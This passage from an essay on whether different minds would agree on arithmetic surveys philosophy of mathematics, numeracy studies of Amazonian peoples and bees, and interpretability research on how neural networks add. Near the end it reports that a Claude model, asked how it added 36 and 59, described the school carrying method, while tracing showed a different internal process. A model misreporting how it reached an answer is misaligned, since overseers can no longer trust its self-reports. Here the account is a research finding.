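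Michael Dummett's reading of Wittgenstein would threaten agreement more directly. He took Wittgenstein to hold that the necessity of each new result comes from a decision to treat it as necessary. Two careful workers calculating 7^12 could then agree on every step up to the last multiplication and get different answers there, without either being wrong. *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, a short paper that compares the two interpretations, finds Stroud's closer to the text but criticises it for leaving out the role of decision, which the paper tries to restore.

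People who calculate don't treat each result as a fresh decision. When Ferguson's digits of π differed from Shanks's, for example, Ferguson looked for a mistake. A defender of Dummett's reading could answer that people have also settled on treating such differences as mistakes. That might explain why we hold each other to one answer, but it leaves open whether anyone who accepts the recursion equations could decide on a different one without contradicting them.

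### Bloor's alternative mathematics

Real cases would be better evidence than imaginary traders, because the imaginary cases leave so much unspecified. The sociologist David Bloor looked for real ones in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, first published in 1976, which includes the chapter "Can There Be an Alternative Mathematics?" The book was part of what he called the strong programme in the sociology of science. In Brian Martin's summary, a sociologist following this programme looks for the causes of beliefs, explains true and false beliefs in the same way, and accepts that the theory applies to itself.

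One of Bloor's examples is the ancient Greek view that one is not a number. Euclid defined a number as a multitude made up of units, so the smallest number was two. This changes some general claims, such as "every number is greater than one", which was true for Euclid but is false for us. Calculations still give the same results, because a Greek who put a unit with three units had four, and a Greek who correctly multiplied thirteen sevens together would have reached our value of 7^13.

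In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, Bloor proposed a connection between social processes and the style and content of mathematics. He drew on Mary Douglas's anthropology and on Imre Lakatos's history of a dispute about solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler had claimed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a square picture frame with mitred corners it gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians refused to call such solids polyhedra, while others restricted the theorem to exclude them. Bloor theorised that a group's organisation affects how it treats such misfits.

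He may well be right, and if so, mathematicians in a differently organised society could end up with different definitions and theorems. But those who refused to count the picture frame as a polyhedron and those who accepted it could all work out 16 − 32 + 16. They disagreed about what to call a polyhedron and what to claim about polyhedra in general.

Timm Triplett argued in 1986 that Bloor had failed to justify a relativist view of mathematics and needed to give examples. *Alternative mathematics and the strong programme*, a reply to Triplett, answers that Triplett had concentrated on the wrong chapter, that the examples are in the next one, and that even Triplett's own example of a basic mathematical truth is socially relative. Van Bendegem sympathises with Bloor's aim but doesn't find his examples convincing, so he offers vague mathematics and two other examples instead. Coulter also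 wants a sociology that covers all knowledge, including mathematics, but objects to Bloor's search for causes.

Looking for the causes of arithmetical beliefs need not lead to relativism about sums. A village might teach its children that 12 × 12 = 144 because its merchants sell eggs by the gross. A sociologist could explain this with the same methods she would use to explain a false belief, but her explanation would give no reason to expect another village to get 145.

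### Different arithmetic or a different subject

Someone who meets people whose sums seem odd has to decide whether they add differently or are doing something else. W. V. Quine argued that the interpreter's evidence limits the choice. Suppose that someone uses "and" wherever we would use "or", and "or" wherever we would use "and". We would translate his "and" as "or" rather than credit him with a new logic, because only its use could show what the word means. Quine said the same about reports of peoples who accept contradictions, writing that "pre-logicality is a trait injected by bad translators". If villagers happily assert a sentence that a translator has rendered as "*p* and not *p*", this is overwhelming evidence against his translation.

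The argument carries over to arithmetic. If people write 2 # 3 = 6 and 4 # 5 = 20, # obviously means "times", and nobody would accuse them of adding badly. One example can mislead, since 2 # 2 = 4 fits both plus and times, so a translator has to look at the pattern across several results.

Neil Tennant maintained on an email list about the foundations of mathematics that even an eccentric philosopher of mathematics would accept that 7 + 5 necessarily makes 12. Vaughan Pratt replied that a link between sums was more necessary than either sum alone. If 7 + 5 no longer made 12, he said, then 8 + 6 would no longer make 14. In *extra-terrestrial math etc*, a message to the same list, Thayer (1997) suggested that such links would let us translate an alien system into ours. For example, people who use Minsky's numerals, which have no 4, write 7 + 5 = 11 and 8 + 6 = 13. Both results are one lower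 than ours, so a translator can work out the renaming. If people wrote 7 + 5 = 11 but agreed with us about every other sum, no renaming would work. They would also accept 7 + 4 = 11, so by their own rule for successors 7 + 5 would equal 12, and their answer of 11 would be a mistake.

Donald Davidson extended Quine's idea from logic to beliefs in general. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them, because otherwise she could never work out what their words are about. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Speakers can still make many particular errors, but the interpreter can identify an error only if she and the speakers agree about most other things.

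Charity can't show that aliens do arithmetic, and an interpreter who assumes they do may be forcing it on them. If interpreters translate every systematic oddity until it matches our sums, all the aliens they interpret will agree with us, and a sceptic may object that this makes the agreement worthless. The objection is partly right, but whether any translation into sums fits what the aliens do is a matter of evidence. No such translation works for Minsky's six-hour clock, for example, although we can still understand it as a clock.

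The principle of charity also gives us less reason to expect shared arithmetic than shared logic. An interpreter could never find out what people believed if they were willing to assert and deny anything, but she could still learn what people who never added thought about the weather, their relatives and the price of wood.

She could learn more about the wood sellers by watching how they handle coins. Suppose they call 12 beams laid flat "more" than 24 in a stack, but always want 120 coins for a heap priced at 120, whether the buyer hands the coins over in a bag or scatters them across a table. Then they have the concept of how many and use it for money, but they price timber in a way we find strange. If a buyer could instead settle that bill with 20 coins by spreading them far enough apart, the sellers' word for "more" would follow area even for coins, and she would have no reason yet to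 think they did sums with whole numbers.

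## Human groups and honeybees with approximate number

Nobody can give the wood sellers the coin test, but psychologists have run similar tests on people whose languages have few words for exact numbers, and on honeybees. Both can tell larger quantities from smaller ones. Calculating 7^13 requires more than that, because an answer that is off by one is wrong.

### The approximate number sense

Anyone can see that a group of 50 people is larger than a group of 20 without counting either (an example from *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude*). Psychologists call this ability the approximate number sense. Its error grows with the quantities being compared, and babies and many animals have it too. But people recognise the exact number in groups of fewer than about four almost at once, and researchers disagree about whether a separate system does this.

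Weber's law says that the error grows in proportion to the quantity. Suppose a person's estimates typically miss by 15%, so that her estimates of 10 objects have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 and her estimates of 100 have a spread of 15. If her errors follow the usual bell curve, we can work out how often she would pick the larger of two groups that differ by one:

```
10 against 11
  Spread of each estimate:       1.5 and 1.65
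  Spread of their difference:    √(1.5² + 1.65²) = 2.23
  True difference:               1, which is 0.45 of that spread
  Picks the larger group:        67% of the time

100 against 101
  Spread of each estimate:       15 and 15.15
  Spread of their difference:    √(15² + 15.15²) = 21.3
  True difference:               1, which is 0.05 of that spread
  Picks the larger group:        52% of the time
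```

Guessing would give 50%, so she can hardly tell 100 from 101. She would do as well with 100 against 110 as with 10 against 11, because only the ratio matters. If her errors are independent, she could average 14 looks at each group and pick 11 over 10 about 95% of the time, but she would need about 1,230 looks at each to do the same for 101 over 100. Someone who counts needs only one careful count of each group.

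### Matching batteries and spools with the Pirahã

The Pirahã are a group of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon and trade without money. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) translated their language's three words for quantity as "roughly one", "two" and "many". He tested seven villagers, though four men provided most of the data. In the main tasks, he laid out batteries or nuts on his side of a stick and asked the participant to put the same number of batteries on the other side.

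When Gordon laid out a plain row of objects, participants matched it correctly about three-quarters of the time, even for the largest sets of eight to ten. They did much worse when the row pointed away from them or when he hid the objects after one second. Surprisingly, they were almost perfect with seven to ten objects in uneven rows. Gordon thought the gaps had split the row into groups of two or three, which people could match one at a time.

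The errors followed Weber's law. Above three objects, their spread was about 15% of the number shown, roughly the same as when college students estimate quantities. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities even as small as four or five, and that this was a rare case of a language limiting what its speakers can think.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools of thread and uninflated balloons. The participants had to lay out as many balloons as there were spools:

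| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| In an even row | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

People with no words for exact numbers could match large sets exactly when they could see both rows side by side. When they had to keep track of the quantity across time or space, they estimated it, with a spread of 15% to 21%.

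Frank and colleagues also asked people to describe a pile of spools as it grew from one to ten or shrank from ten to one. Everyone used the same word for a single spool when the pile was growing, and people also used that word for as many as six spools when it was shrinking. The word seems to mean something like "few", in which case Pirahã would have no word even for exactly one.

Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse on the plain row because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a page from the laboratory that ran the second study, adds that Gordon lacked a good translator and that his participants may have thought a rough match was enough. But a later team repeated the task and again found that Pirahã speakers could not consistently match more than three objects, so the dispute isn't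 over.

Even perfect matching would not prove that a participant knows how many spools there are. Frank and colleagues point out that she can succeed by putting one balloon next to each spool, much as Wolfram's transport network could fill its seats without a total. But she must understand that one extra balloon spoils the match. This understanding is an important part of the idea of a successor, and the Pirahã seem to have it without numerals.

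### Mundurukú sums and number lines

About 7,000 people in the Brazilian state of Pará speak Mundurukú, which has number words only up to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) compared 55 of them with ten French speakers. Mundurukú speakers used the word for five, which also means "a handful", for anything from five to nine dots. When shown exactly five dots, they used it only 28% of the time.

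The Mundurukú could still compare large sets. When shown two sets of 20 to 80 dots each, even the youngest participants picked the larger 70.5% of the time. The Weber fraction, which is smaller when judgments are more precise, was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. The Mundurukú could also add approximately. They watched two sets of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was more or less than a third set, and every group of participants was right at least 80% of the time.

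Exact subtraction was much harder. Participants saw some dots go into a can and some come out, then pointed to a picture of zero, one or two dots to show how many were left. They were nearly always right when the can started with fewer than four dots. When it started with eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. French speakers had little trouble in either case.

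Under Weber's law, a subtraction with a small answer can still be hard, because the spread of each estimate grows in proportion to the number. If the spread is 0.17 times the number, then in 8 − 6 the estimate of 8 has a spread of 1.36 and the estimate of 6 has a spread of 1.02, so their difference has a spread of √(1.36² + 1.02²) = 1.7. That is too large to reliably distinguish the correct answer, 2, from 1. For 3 − 1, which has the same answer, the spread is about 0.5.

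In *Log or linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues asked Mundurukú speakers to place numbers along a line. The speakers spaced them logarithmically, so that equal ratios, rather than equal differences, had equal lengths. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 10, the number 2 is 30% of the way along and 5 is 70%, while on an evenly spaced line they are at 11% and 44%. Western adults spaced small numbers and written numerals evenly, but they spaced large groups of dots or tones that they could not easily count logarithmically.

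Schooling seems to affect how people space numbers along a line. *Money counts* reports that Mundurukú participants with more education spaced Portuguese numerals evenly but still spaced their own number words logarithmically. The same paper warns that people may solve the task by judging proportions, so their answers don't necessarily reveal a mental number line. *More linear than log?* reports that Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea put numbers only at the two ends of the line, so even the habit of spreading numbers along a line may be learned.

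Placing numbers on a logarithmic line doesn't change their arithmetic. Engineers used such a line for centuries on the slide rule. They multiplied 3 by 2 by laying the length for 2 after the length for 3, which gave the length for 6, and nobody took this to mean that 2 + 3 = 6.

### Whether number words create exact number

Gordon's results suggest that people cannot have the idea of an exact large number without words for it. Frank and colleagues make the weaker claim that number words are a technology for remembering and comparing exact quantities. Pica and colleagues add that words alone are not enough, since the Mundurukú have a word for five but use it loosely. They think the crucial step is a counting routine, which pairs each object with the next word in a fixed list.

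A study of another Amazonian language fits that suggestion. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, tested 12 speakers of Awetý, in which linguists had reported at most ten number words. Everyone who took the counting test reached 20 without hesitation and said they could go no further in Awetý. The words describe counting on the body. Seven means roughly "a pair has crossed over to the other hand", and 20 means "our feet are complete".

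The Awetý speakers matched rows of up to 20 blocks, presented in random order, with 96% accuracy, compared with 98% for 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. When they had to remember a series of knocks, the Awetý speakers scored 88% and the Portuguese speakers 93%. The samples were too small to show whether such differences are real. The researchers did not test quantities above 20, which are beyond the range of Awetý number words and for which the theories make different predictions.

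Some of the Tsimane' of Bolivia can count only to about 20, while others reach 40 or more. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues report that in the harder matching tasks, people who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch from exact answers to estimates once the quantity passed their own highest count. By contrast, *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne, often by arranging objects in space.

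The evidence therefore favours the weaker claim. People can keep track of an exact quantity with a row of objects or a pattern, but most have found a list of words more convenient. Which number words a group has also depends on its needs. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes Amazonian communities that borrowed Spanish numerals or made up new expressions as economic pressure and contact with outsiders increased. These communities now had more reason to do arithmetic, and they didn't have to correct their existing arithmetic first.

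### Whether an estimate disagrees with an exact answer

A Mundurukú speaker who sees four dots leave a group of six and points to one dot has made a mistake, not proposed that 6 − 4 = 1. If she had a rival rule, we would expect her and her neighbours to keep giving the same wrong answer, and they don't. Gordon's participants made many errors, but their estimates scattered around the answers our arithmetic gives, with averages almost identical to the correct ones.

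If a rough estimator says that seven nuts and seven nuts make "about fifteen", her answer is compatible with 14 but also with 15, so she agrees with us less fully than someone who counts does. If she put 7^13 at about a hundred billion, she would be right as an approximation, but she would have no way to tell whether the exact answer was 96,889,010,407 or the next number up.

A real conflict would arise if she claimed that quantities she couldn't tell apart were equal. To her, 10 looks like 11, 11 looks like 12, and so on up to 20. If each of these pairs were equal, 10 would equal 12, and eventually 10 would equal 20, but she can easily see that 10 and 20 differ. So "looks the same" must mean something other than "equals", much as "few" in Van Bendegem's vague mathematics doesn't name a particular number.

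### Written traditions in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica

Groups that developed written arithmetic give a different type of evidence because we can check their exact results against each other. Mesopotamian scribes wrote numbers in base 60 and used them for rations, land and wages. The Chinese *Nine Chapters*, compiled about two thousand years ago, deals with fields, taxes and the exchange of grain, and Chinese officials calculated in base ten with rods laid on a flat surface. The Maya wrote dots for ones, bars for fives and a shell for zero. Their surviving calculations are mostly about dates and astronomy, and use columns for 1, 20 and 360 days.

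A Maya book now called the Dresden Codex tracks the planet Venus. It treats five Venus cycles of 584 days as equal to eight years of 365 days, since both come to 2,920. The three systems write this number in different ways:

| System | Columns | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamian | 48, 40 | 48 × 60 + 40 |
| Chinese | 2, 9, 2, blank | 2 × 1,000 + 9 × 100 + 2 × 10 |
| Maya | 8, 2, 0 | 8 × 360 + 2 × 20 + 0 |

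All three peoples also measured the month from one new moon to the next. The Codex fits 405 months into 11,960 days. A Chinese calendar reform of 104 BCE set the month at 29 43/81 days, and later Babylonian astronomers used a value in sixtieths. We can multiply each by 405:

```
Maya:         405 months                                        = 11,960 days
Chinese:      405 × 29 43/81                                    = 11,960 days
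Babylonian:   405 × (29 + 31/60 + 50/60^2 + 8/60^3 + 20/60^4)   = 11,959.89 days
```

The exact match between the Maya and Chinese figures is partly luck, because the Moon takes about 11,959.89 days. The Babylonian figure differs slightly because it rests on a different estimate of the Moon's cycle, and any of the three peoples could have checked the others' multiplication. Mesopotamia and China had some indirect contact in later centuries, but historians have no good evidence that either taught the Maya arithmetic.

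Modern scholars worked out how to read the Maya numerals partly by looking for values that made the calculations come out right. A few fixed values make hundreds of entries fit, which would be very unlikely if the scribes had been doing something else. This counts against the possible objection that the method is circular because an interpreter who always assumes correct sums will always find them.

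Ancient scribes also did sums with no practical purpose. The Rhind papyrus, copied in Egypt around 1550 BCE, lists 7 houses, 49 cats, 343 mice, 2,301 ears of grain and 16,807 measures, and gives the total as 19,607. These are the first five powers of 7, except that the fourth should be 2,401. The total is correct, and beside the list the scribe also reached it by multiplying 2,801 by 7. A reader could therefore find the mistake from the papyrus alone, without modern arithmetic.

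### Arithmetic built from the body

One explanation for this agreement is that all these people had similar bodies and handled similar objects. The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez developed this view in *Where Mathematics Comes From*. Petricek (2018), in *Would aliens understand lambda calculus*, reports their central claim that people have access only to the mathematics that human brains and minds produce.

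According to their theory, arithmetic starts with a small inborn ability. If experimenters secretly change the number of toys behind a curtain, six-month-old babies look longer at the unexpected result, which suggests they can do very small sums. People then extend this ability by metaphor, understanding numbers through familiar experiences. In one metaphor, numbers are collections of objects. We "add" onions and carrots to a soup, and we say 7 is "bigger" than 5. Since the soup is the same whichever goes in first, we expect *a* + *b* to equal *b* + *a*. This metaphor works poorly for zero, because a collection of no objects hardly seems to be a collection, but other metaphors can account for it. More abstract mathematics comes from metaphors built on these.

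Another basic metaphor treats numbers as movement along a line, and comparing the two metaphors shows a limit of the theory. Three onions and two onions make five onions, and three paces followed by two paces make five paces. The experiences have little in common, but the sums match because counting either onions or paces produces a chain without repeats, like the strings that Minsky's A-machines make. A reasoner whose only model was walking round a small island might develop clock arithmetic instead. Bodily experience can therefore affect which system a reasoner finds first, but not what 3 + 2 equals on a path that never returns to its start.

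A defender of Lakoff and Núñez could reply that their theory is about where concepts come from and was never meant to predict different sums. It does give good reason to doubt that every alien would share our concepts. Petricek thinks that human-like aliens in a human-like world would probably develop similar ideas, but that the sentient ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which knows of no other being, might have only the number one. He also imagines a swarm living in a chaotic gas, which would have no experience of containers because nothing around it has a clear inside or outside. But the members of the swarm could still count each other, like Atiyah's bits of protoplasm.

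### Honeybees that add and subtract one

Núñez has since argued against calling an animal's sense of quantity a sense of number, and he applied the point to the best-known experiment on insects. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues taught bees to treat blue as a sign to add one and yellow as a sign to subtract one (*Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, 2019). A bee saw a group of coloured shapes and then chose between two other groups. If it had seen two blue shapes, the correct choice was the group of three. Cosmos' *Honeybees can do maths* gives the number of trained bees as 14. Howard told Scientific American that the bees began by choosing at random and improved to about 80% correct.

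In the later tests, the bees chose correctly nearly seven times in ten, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Have you heard the buzz Honeybees can count*. They also succeeded with a starting number they hadn't seen in training. Adrian Dyer, one of the researchers, argues that they weren't just choosing any larger number when they saw blue. After two blue shapes, for example, they might have to choose between three and four, both more than two.

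Núñez told the Monitor that this shows only that bees can tell quantities apart, which he calls "quantical" rather than numerical cognition. He objects that their performance is not exact. Bees may also be able to distinguish only small groups. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reviewed earlier experiments and found that none of the insects could distinguish quantities above four.

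Another objection is that bees may not use the number of objects at all. If experimenters keep the total black area the same but divide it into more squares, the total edge length increases. One square with 2-centimetre sides has 8 centimetres of edge, while four squares with 1-centimetre sides cover the same area and have 16. A bee that preferred more edge would seem to prefer more squares.

MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested whether 20 bees chose by number. They rewarded half for choosing cards with more shapes and half for choosing cards with fewer. With new shapes, the bees chose correctly 71% of the time. The experimenters then offered cards with two shapes each, some of which had more edge, more alternation of dark and light, and shapes spread over a wider area. A bee choosing by number would have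 had no preference, but about two-thirds of choices followed these visual cues. When the cues and the number favored different cards, only 37% of choices followed the number. A simulated network of nine neurons, which responded only to the alternation of dark and light, could also learn the task.

This experiment tested choosing more or fewer, so it doesn't refute the result on adding and subtracting, but the same objection could apply there. A bee might learn that blue means "choose slightly more edge than before", which would favour three shapes over four without any counting. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, two other critics, Shaki and Fischer, wanted tests that reach the same result in different ways, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used thousands of patterns and controlled for several visual cues. In *Achieving arithmetic learning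 in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, they say they do not claim to have fully shown anything more complex than adding or subtracting one.

### Bees as a stand-in for aliens

The researchers behind these experiments later proposed bees as a model for alien minds, and Universe Today reports that they made the case in the journal *Leonardo*. In an article on Space.com, they argue that if humans and bees can both do mathematics, it might form the basis of a universal language. They write that the ability to add or subtract one "theoretically allows bees to represent all of the natural numbers", and ask whether different species might develop something like dialects of mathematics.

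To get from adding one to having all the natural numbers, a bee would have to use the result of each addition as the start of the next and keep going. Nobody has shown a bee doing this even as far as ten, and Minsky's A-machines left the same step open. Experimenters also chose the rule and taught it to the bees by rewarding right choices with sugar. SETI couldn't do this, because a sender like Freudenthal can't reward a distant receiver for a correct guess.

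Bees and humans also aren't fully independent cases. Howard (2019), in *Data from*, the summary published with the experiment's data, says that over 400 million years of evolution separate them, while VICE's *do bees hold the key to communicating with aliens* puts the split at more than 600 million years ago. Either way, they had a common ancestor, and both may have inherited some sense of quantity from it, which would make them one example rather than two. If each evolved the ability independently, the case for alien arithmetic is stronger, but both did so on a planet full of flowers, predators and other separate things, so we can't infer from them what would happen on Rovelli's fluid planet.

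The problem is greater for human groups, who share almost everything that might affect how they reason about number. When Pirahã villagers and college students estimate quantities with about the same error, their similar brains are enough to explain it. The written traditions are better evidence that different numerals and purposes don't change the results, but the people who used them also had human brains and ten fingers.

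However, shared ancestry weakens only the evidence for agreement. If the Pirahã have no word for exactly one, despite having human brains, human hands and plenty of objects to count, then these are not enough to give a group numerals. An alien that lacked some of them would have even less reason to invent numerals.

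## Neural networks that learned to calculate

The scribes, villagers and bees all evolved on one planet, so their agreement could come from shared ancestry. Artificial neural networks don't share that ancestry, although people build and train them. Researchers can also read every number inside a network and change any of them to see what happens, so they can often work out how the network reaches an answer.

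### Learning sums from examples

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program gives the network a question such as 3 + 4, and the network produces a score for each possible answer. The program then changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have improved the right answer's score, and repeats this with other questions. Nobody gives the network a rule for adding. The computer it runs on can add, but the network can't make it add the numbers in the question, just as a person can't answer a chemistry question by consulting the chemistry of her own brain.

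In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a dial with 113 positions, where the number after 112 is 0. There are 12,769 such sums (113 × 113), and their main network was trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of the training sums right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got nearly all the others right too. Machine learning researchers call this late improvement "grokking".

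The change was less sudden than it looked. Nanda and colleagues found that a general method had been developing in the weights alongside the memorised answers. Training also penalised large weights throughout, and accuracy jumped when this penalty removed the memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That may be too generous, since the network can only add on one dial, but it did have a rule that worked on sums it had never seen.

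### Adding by rotation

The rule works like a clock. Each hour on an ordinary clock is 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are another 90. Together they make 390, which is one full turn and 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network does the same with 113 positions, except that adding 1 moves the hand several places at once. On one of its dials, the hand moves 14 places. Here is 50 + 80 on that dial:

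```
50 moves the hand    700/113 of a turn =  6 full turns and  22/113
80 moves the hand  1,120/113 of a turn =  9 full turns and 103/113
Together            22/113 + 103/113   =  1 full turn  and  12/113
17 moves the hand    238/113 of a turn =  2 full turns and  12/113
```

The hand ends up where 17 would put it, and 17 is correct, because 130 − 113 = 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with the formulas students learn in trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the hand. An answer exactly where the hand points scores 1, and one on the opposite side of the dial scores about −1.

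One dial would be risky. The number 9 is at 13/113 of a turn, only about 3 degrees past 17, so a small error could turn 17 into 9. The main network used five dials, on which adding 1 moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Places moved for each 1 | Score of 17 | Score of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
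| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | 1.395 |

The two answers are very close together on the first dial but on nearly opposite sides of the second. To check that the network relied on these dials, Nanda and colleagues removed them from its calculation, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed everything except the dials, the network did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

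### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues later reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained networks to add on a dial with 59 positions and concluded that some networks rotated a hand, which they called the Clock method, while others used what they called the Pizza method.

The Pizza method places both numbers on the circle and finds the point halfway between them. With 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, this point is on the line that runs through the centre from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. The halfway points for 11 + 2, 12 + 1, 9 + 4, 8 + 5 and 7 + 6 are on the same line, and all these sums come to 1 o'clock. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is nearest to the point. This avoids the multiplication that the Clock method needs.

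The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A circle with 59 positions has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. The networks compensated by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their Pizza networks with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

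In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each supposed type, and found that both arranged pairs of numbers in the same disc-shaped pattern. After training hundreds more, they concluded that both types add the two points as in the Pizza method, and that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A network that kept its two inputs separate for longer produced a doughnut-shaped pattern instead, but this can be flattened into the disc.

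If the networks learned two methods, they illustrate the earlier proof that correct methods must reach the same answers. If they learned only one, they are better evidence for Minsky's claim that separate searches tend to find the same simple process, although these searches all used similar networks and the same table of sums. The table matters because it taught the networks that 30 + 40 = 11, which is correct on a dial with 59 positions but wrong for counting objects.

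### How language models add

Language models learn from a much less tidy source, huge amounts of text, by predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a group of digits. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three of these models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

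The three models represent numbers in a form that resembles a spiral staircase. Height shows roughly how large a number is, and the position around the stairs repeats at regular intervals. The models use at least four intervals (2, 5, 10 and 100), whereas a true spiral has only one. Each interval can be treated as a circle. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of 10, a model adds 6/10 of a turn to 9/10 of a turn. The total is one full turn plus 5/10, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, 95 and 96 are easy to confuse because they are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle of 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

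Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J the wrong first number, then replacing its internal code for that number with values they had calculated from the spiral for the right one. This restored the score of the correct answer almost as well as copying in the model's own code for the right number. The spiral worked less well for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably use something besides the spiral for these tasks. Another team thinks models add with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one method.

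Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, at about 92, while another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate was off by 3, but the sum was exact. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given 95, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. A person with only an approximate number sense has no second path. If her estimates of 95 had a spread of 15%, like those of the Pirahã, they would land between 90 and 100 only about 27% of the time, and even then she wouldn't know which number in that range was right.

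Estimating a large number's size and finding its last digit aren't enough to determine it exactly. Powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1 in turn, so 7^13 ends in 7. But someone who also knew its size to within 1% would still have to choose among about 194 million numbers ending in 7.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation, and some of what it shows may come from the researchers' tools rather than the model. But if the tracing is right about the two paths, a reasoner can give a correct answer and a false account of how it got there. An alien's description of its own arithmetic could be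 just as unreliable, so humans would do better to check its answers.

The part of the network that handled 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. For example, it helped the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36) in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The model had therefore learned something more general than which digits usually follow "36 + 59 =".

### Longer numbers

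Accuracy drops as numbers get longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add pairs of random numbers and give only the answer. They used 100 pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a calculating tool fell well below 100% on the longer sums, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Two types of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

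The first is misalignment, where the model adds digits from the wrong columns. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the model shifts the first number one place to the left, the result starts with 5,679. How a model groups digits seems to contribute. GPT-5 reads them in groups of three from the left, so it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, whereas people write 1,234,567. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that the two groupings matched.

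The second type involves carrying when a column adds up to 9 or 10, where a difference of 1 decides whether a carry is needed. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. People usually add from the right, so they know about the carry before they write the leftmost digit. A language model writes from the left, so it has to get that digit right before it has written any of the columns that determine it.

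Bie and colleagues found that these carrying errors appeared to be independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. About one column in five is borderline in a random sum, so a 100-digit sum has around 19. A model that got only 1% of them wrong would make at least one carrying error in about 17% of such sums.

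Multiplication is harder than addition because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 3-digit numbers need 9 small products, and two 5-digit numbers need 25. Carries are also larger. Adding two numbers never requires a carry above 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column comes to 170, so 17 is carried. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without writing out their reasoning, most models get over 90% of 3-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models can't do 5-digit ones.

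Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplications. The accuracy of one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, fell quickly as the numbers grew:

| Digits in the two numbers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 2.6% |
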